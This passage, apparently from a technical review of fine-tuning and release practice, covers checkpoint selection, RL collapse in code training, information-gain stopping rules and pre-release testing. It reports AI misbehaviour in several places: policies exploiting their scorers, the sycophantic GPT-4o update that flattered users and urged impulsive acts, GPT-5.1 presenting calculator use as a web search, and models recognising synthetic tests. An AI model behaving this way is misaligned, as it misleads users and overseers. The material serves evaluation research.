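| Reward on uncertain questions | 20.3% | 75.4% | 20.2% |

No method was consistently best, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The new method adds almost no overhead, but it still relies on the training reward, so it would probably not help if the policy had learned to exploit the scorer on difficult questions.

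### When the last checkpoint is hard to beat

In SFT, a developer may gain very little by searching for a better checkpoint, even though performance varies within a run. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied 75 SFT runs on models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 percentage points.

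On 60 of the mathematics runs, checkpoints chosen by accuracy on about 310 validation questions scored an average of 0.01 points higher than the last checkpoints on separate test questions, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Choosing by validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts the reference answers, was worse than keeping the last checkpoint by 0.70 points (0.09 to 1.37). In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, even choosing with 1,024 validation questions gained only 0.09 points (−0.06 to +0.22).

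Part of the difference in scores between checkpoints is luck. If ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent mistakes on 300 questions, the highest of the ten scores will average about 74%. Real checkpoints from one run share many mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but a developer who uses the same questions to select a checkpoint and report its score will still overstate its quality. Chang and colleagues avoid this by testing on questions they didn't use for selection.

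When checkpoints were chosen by accuracy, using the full validation set instead of 32 questions improved the results by 0.32 points in mathematics and 0.87 in commonsense, but most of this gain came from avoiding bad choices based on too few questions. The runs were also short and used fixed, reliable examples, with no scorer to exploit. In RL, the last checkpoint can be far worse than an earlier one.

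### Rise and collapse in code training

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a study from Meta, examined such collapses in Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models wrote solutions to competitive-programming problems and received a reward only if a program judged the solution correct. Most runs used REINFORCE, a basic RL method that makes rewarded answers more likely.

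In a 200-step run with one random seed, the 7B model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by the end. The run shows how severe a collapse can be, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often collapses happen.

Lin then continued training for 20 steps from three checkpoints in that run. Training from step 50 ended at 81%, from step 100 at 77%, and from step 150 at zero. These final scores depend heavily on the step at which training happened to stop. Pass@1 averaged over the 20 steps was much closer, at 27%, 31% and 24%, so the experiment is not strong evidence for going back to the peak.

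In a preliminary comparison, a KL penalty did not prevent collapse. The 7B model went through three successive 50-step runs under each setting, and pass@1 reached at least 94% in every run. Without a penalty, the runs ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. With a coefficient of 0.05, they ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, and with a gradually increasing coefficient, they ended at 0%, 6% and 0%. Lin's explanation is that each new run used the previous run's damaged final model as its reference, so the penalty held the policy close to a bad model.

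#### Ten campaigns of 20 steps

The main experiments chained ten short training runs, which Lin calls campaigns. In the untreated version, each campaign started from the previous campaign's final checkpoint.

The early-stopping version carried forward the peak checkpoint instead. It also set the next campaign's length to three steps more than the previous one took to peak, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. Another method, CARE, compared the final and peak scores after each campaign to determine whether to continue as before, run a shorter campaign or reject the result. In some runs, Lin also replaced REINFORCE with GRPO.

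The table shows the 7B model's results at the end of the tenth campaign.

| Training method | Control | Pass@1 | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE | CARE | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE | Early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | None | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO | CARE | 20.4% | 10.9–28.6% | 5 |
| GRPO | Early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

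Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the untreated result, but both intervals overlap with it. The ranking differed for the 3B model, where CARE reached 9.5%, early stopping 8.2%, GRPO 6.8% and untreated REINFORCE 4.9%. CARE's advantage over untreated REINFORCE was statistically clear at this size, with an interval of 0.4 to 8.9 points when Lin compared runs with the same seed.

#### Two places to lose progress

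A chain of campaigns can lose progress within a campaign, when the policy falls from its peak, or between campaigns, when later ones end lower than earlier ones. GRPO reduced the losses within campaigns only slightly compared with REINFORCE. The 7B model's pass@1 fell from an average peak of 34.3% to a final 16.6% with REINFORCE, a drop of about 17.6 points, and from 36.9% to 20.4% with GRPO, a drop of 16.5 points.

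GRPO seemed to do better between campaigns. With GRPO, the average final score went from 19% in the first campaign to 21% in the tenth, while with REINFORCE it went from 19% to 15%. Lin concludes that GRPO carries progress forward more reliably, but the averages are too erratic to make this certain. With REINFORCE, for example, they doubled from 11% to 22% between the third and fourth campaigns.

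If early stopping and GRPO address different losses, combining them should work better than either alone. The combination beat GRPO alone in two of the three seeds, by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The third seed did well for nine campaigns, but in the tenth it peaked at 35% and finished at zero. The reported score is for the last step, so keeping that campaign's peak checkpoint would have avoided the collapse.

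In the untreated 7B campaigns, an average of 78% of the fall from a peak happened in a single step, so a developer can't count on a gradual decline as a warning. Saving checkpoints often protects better because it works even if nobody sees the collapse coming.

These results are a poor measure of how much training helped overall. The 7B model scored 25% before any training, higher than the average for every method in the table. After five untreated campaigns, it scored 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems but 41.5% in a separate evaluation on problems of matched difficulty, so the size of the collapse depends on the test. In a pilot run, Gemma-3-4B's score also rose from zero to 32.8% and then collapsed back to zero, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to Qwen models.

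### Stopping when a new round adds little

Developers also need to decide when to stop running new rounds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose stopping when a round's data contains little that is new compared with the previous round's. Their measure, like the self-gap signal used with rubrics, can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

Let $D_t$ be the questions and answers that a self-training loop produces in round $t$. The team fine-tunes a small model, Pythia-160M, on $D_{t-1}$ for one pass. It then measures how hard each text $x$ is for this small model $M_{t-1}$ to predict, in nats per token:

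$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_k \log M_{t-1}(x_k \mid x_{<k}).$$

The learnable information gain $C_t$ is the difference between the average for the new data and the average for the old:

$$C_t = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in D_t} \ell(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in D_{t-1}} \ell(x).$$

If the loss is 0.9 nats per token on the old data and 1.4 on the new data, the gain is 0.5. The loop stops when $C_t$ has been below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row, so a first-round value of 0.5 would give a threshold of 0.05.

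The team ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. In the most closely studied run, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3, and accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. This run is called R-Zero in one passage of the paper, but it is listed in the results as a simpler in-house loop that used the true answers for scoring. R-Zero itself, which labels its problems by majority vote, peaked in round 9.

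In all six runs, $C_t$ fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The table compares stopping rules, with the chosen round in brackets. Validation stopping ends the loop when held-out accuracy has not improved for two rounds and keeps the best checkpoint.

| | Last round | Validation stopping | Information gain | Best checkpoint on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house loop | 28.9% (15) | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) |
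| R-Zero | 44.3% (15) | 48.6% (10) | 47.9% (8) | 48.7% (9) |
| Average of six methods | 39.0% | 47.0% | 46.3% | 47.2% |

Validation stopping and the information-gain rule both did much better than running all 15 rounds. They did equally well on the in-house loop, but validation stopping did better on the other five methods, so it is the better choice for a developer who has reliable test questions. The information-gain rule is more useful when no such questions exist, and it added only about 2% to the compute used in each round for an 8B model.

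#### What the measure can't establish

The experiments don't show that a lack of new information causes the later decline. As a loop settles, many quantities shrink from round to round, and any of them might cross a threshold shortly before accuracy peaks. Wang and colleagues also prove that a closed loop can't gain information about a task from its own outputs. But their theorem assumes that nothing from outside enters the loop, so it doesn't explain the decline in the in-house run, which used the true answers.

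A gain of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the data has stopped changing either. If the small model fits the old data perfectly,

$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1}),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of the data in round $t$, $H$ is its entropy, and all three terms are averages per token. Suppose that a model used to choose equally between two one-token answers and now always gives the same one. The KL divergence is 0.69 nats and the entropy has fallen by 0.69 nats, so $C_t$ is zero even though half of the variety has gone.

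A high $C_t$ can be misleading too, because nonsense is also hard to predict. If a policy starts exploiting its scorer in a new way and its answers change, $C_t$ may rise and the rule would let training continue. The team did not test loops with a learned reward model, where this is most likely.

The small model must also match the task. When a loop switched from mathematics to programming, the warning from a small model fitted to the mathematics data came two rounds after accuracy had peaked. After the team refitted the model on the first round of programming data, the warning came one round before the peak.

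### Checks before release

A checkpoint that does well on held-out problems may still have faults that those problems don't cover. Developers therefore run broader checks before releasing a new version and compare it with the version already in use.

Besides checking Llama 2-Chat with a second reward model, Meta used GPT-4 to compare its answers with ChatGPT's. Meta's own reward models gave Llama 2-Chat a clear lead from V3 onwards. The lead was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, although GPT-4 still preferred the latest version more than 60% of the time. In the final human evaluation, on about 4,000 prompts, the 70B model was almost level with ChatGPT, with 36% wins and 31.5% ties.

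Meta's annotators also compared answers from the new and previous versions, but an overall preference can hide the loss of a narrow skill. If poems make up 1% of prompts, a new version that loses every comparison on poems and wins 55% of the others still wins about 54% overall. Meta left coding and reasoning prompts out of its human evaluation, so the results could not have revealed a decline in those skills.

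#### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update had passed OpenAI's checks but made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the individual changes.

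Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they mostly described a change in tone and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although staff had already discussed the risk. The company weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the model.

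The trial with users was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, direct comparisons between answers and patterns of use. If people tend to rate flattery highly, both training and the trial will favour a flattering model. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

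OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect many conversations.

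Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when user trials looked good. By the time a model is rolled back, users have also rated its faulty answers. If those ratings are used to train the next reward model, the fault could return.

#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since started testing new models on its users' recent conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and the last answer, and have the new model write a new one. Automated graders then check these answers for unwanted behaviour to estimate how common it will be after release.

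OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its estimates of the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were closer to a factor of ten. OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-5.4 before the release and made the others afterwards.

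The method can also reveal faults that nobody has written a test for. GPT-5.1 had learned to use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI found that an automated audit of the replayed conversations would have caught this before release. Replayed conversations are also hard for models to distinguish from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it recognised conventional tests built from synthetic examples almost every time.

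Outside researchers can do something similar with public data, though less accurately. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

Rare faults are still hard to find. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, there is less than a 10% chance that it appears in a million replays. The new model also writes only one answer in each conversation. OpenAI found no clear benefit from simulating more answers in early experiments, but a single answer can't show a fault that builds up over several exchanges, such as agreeing a little more with the user each time.
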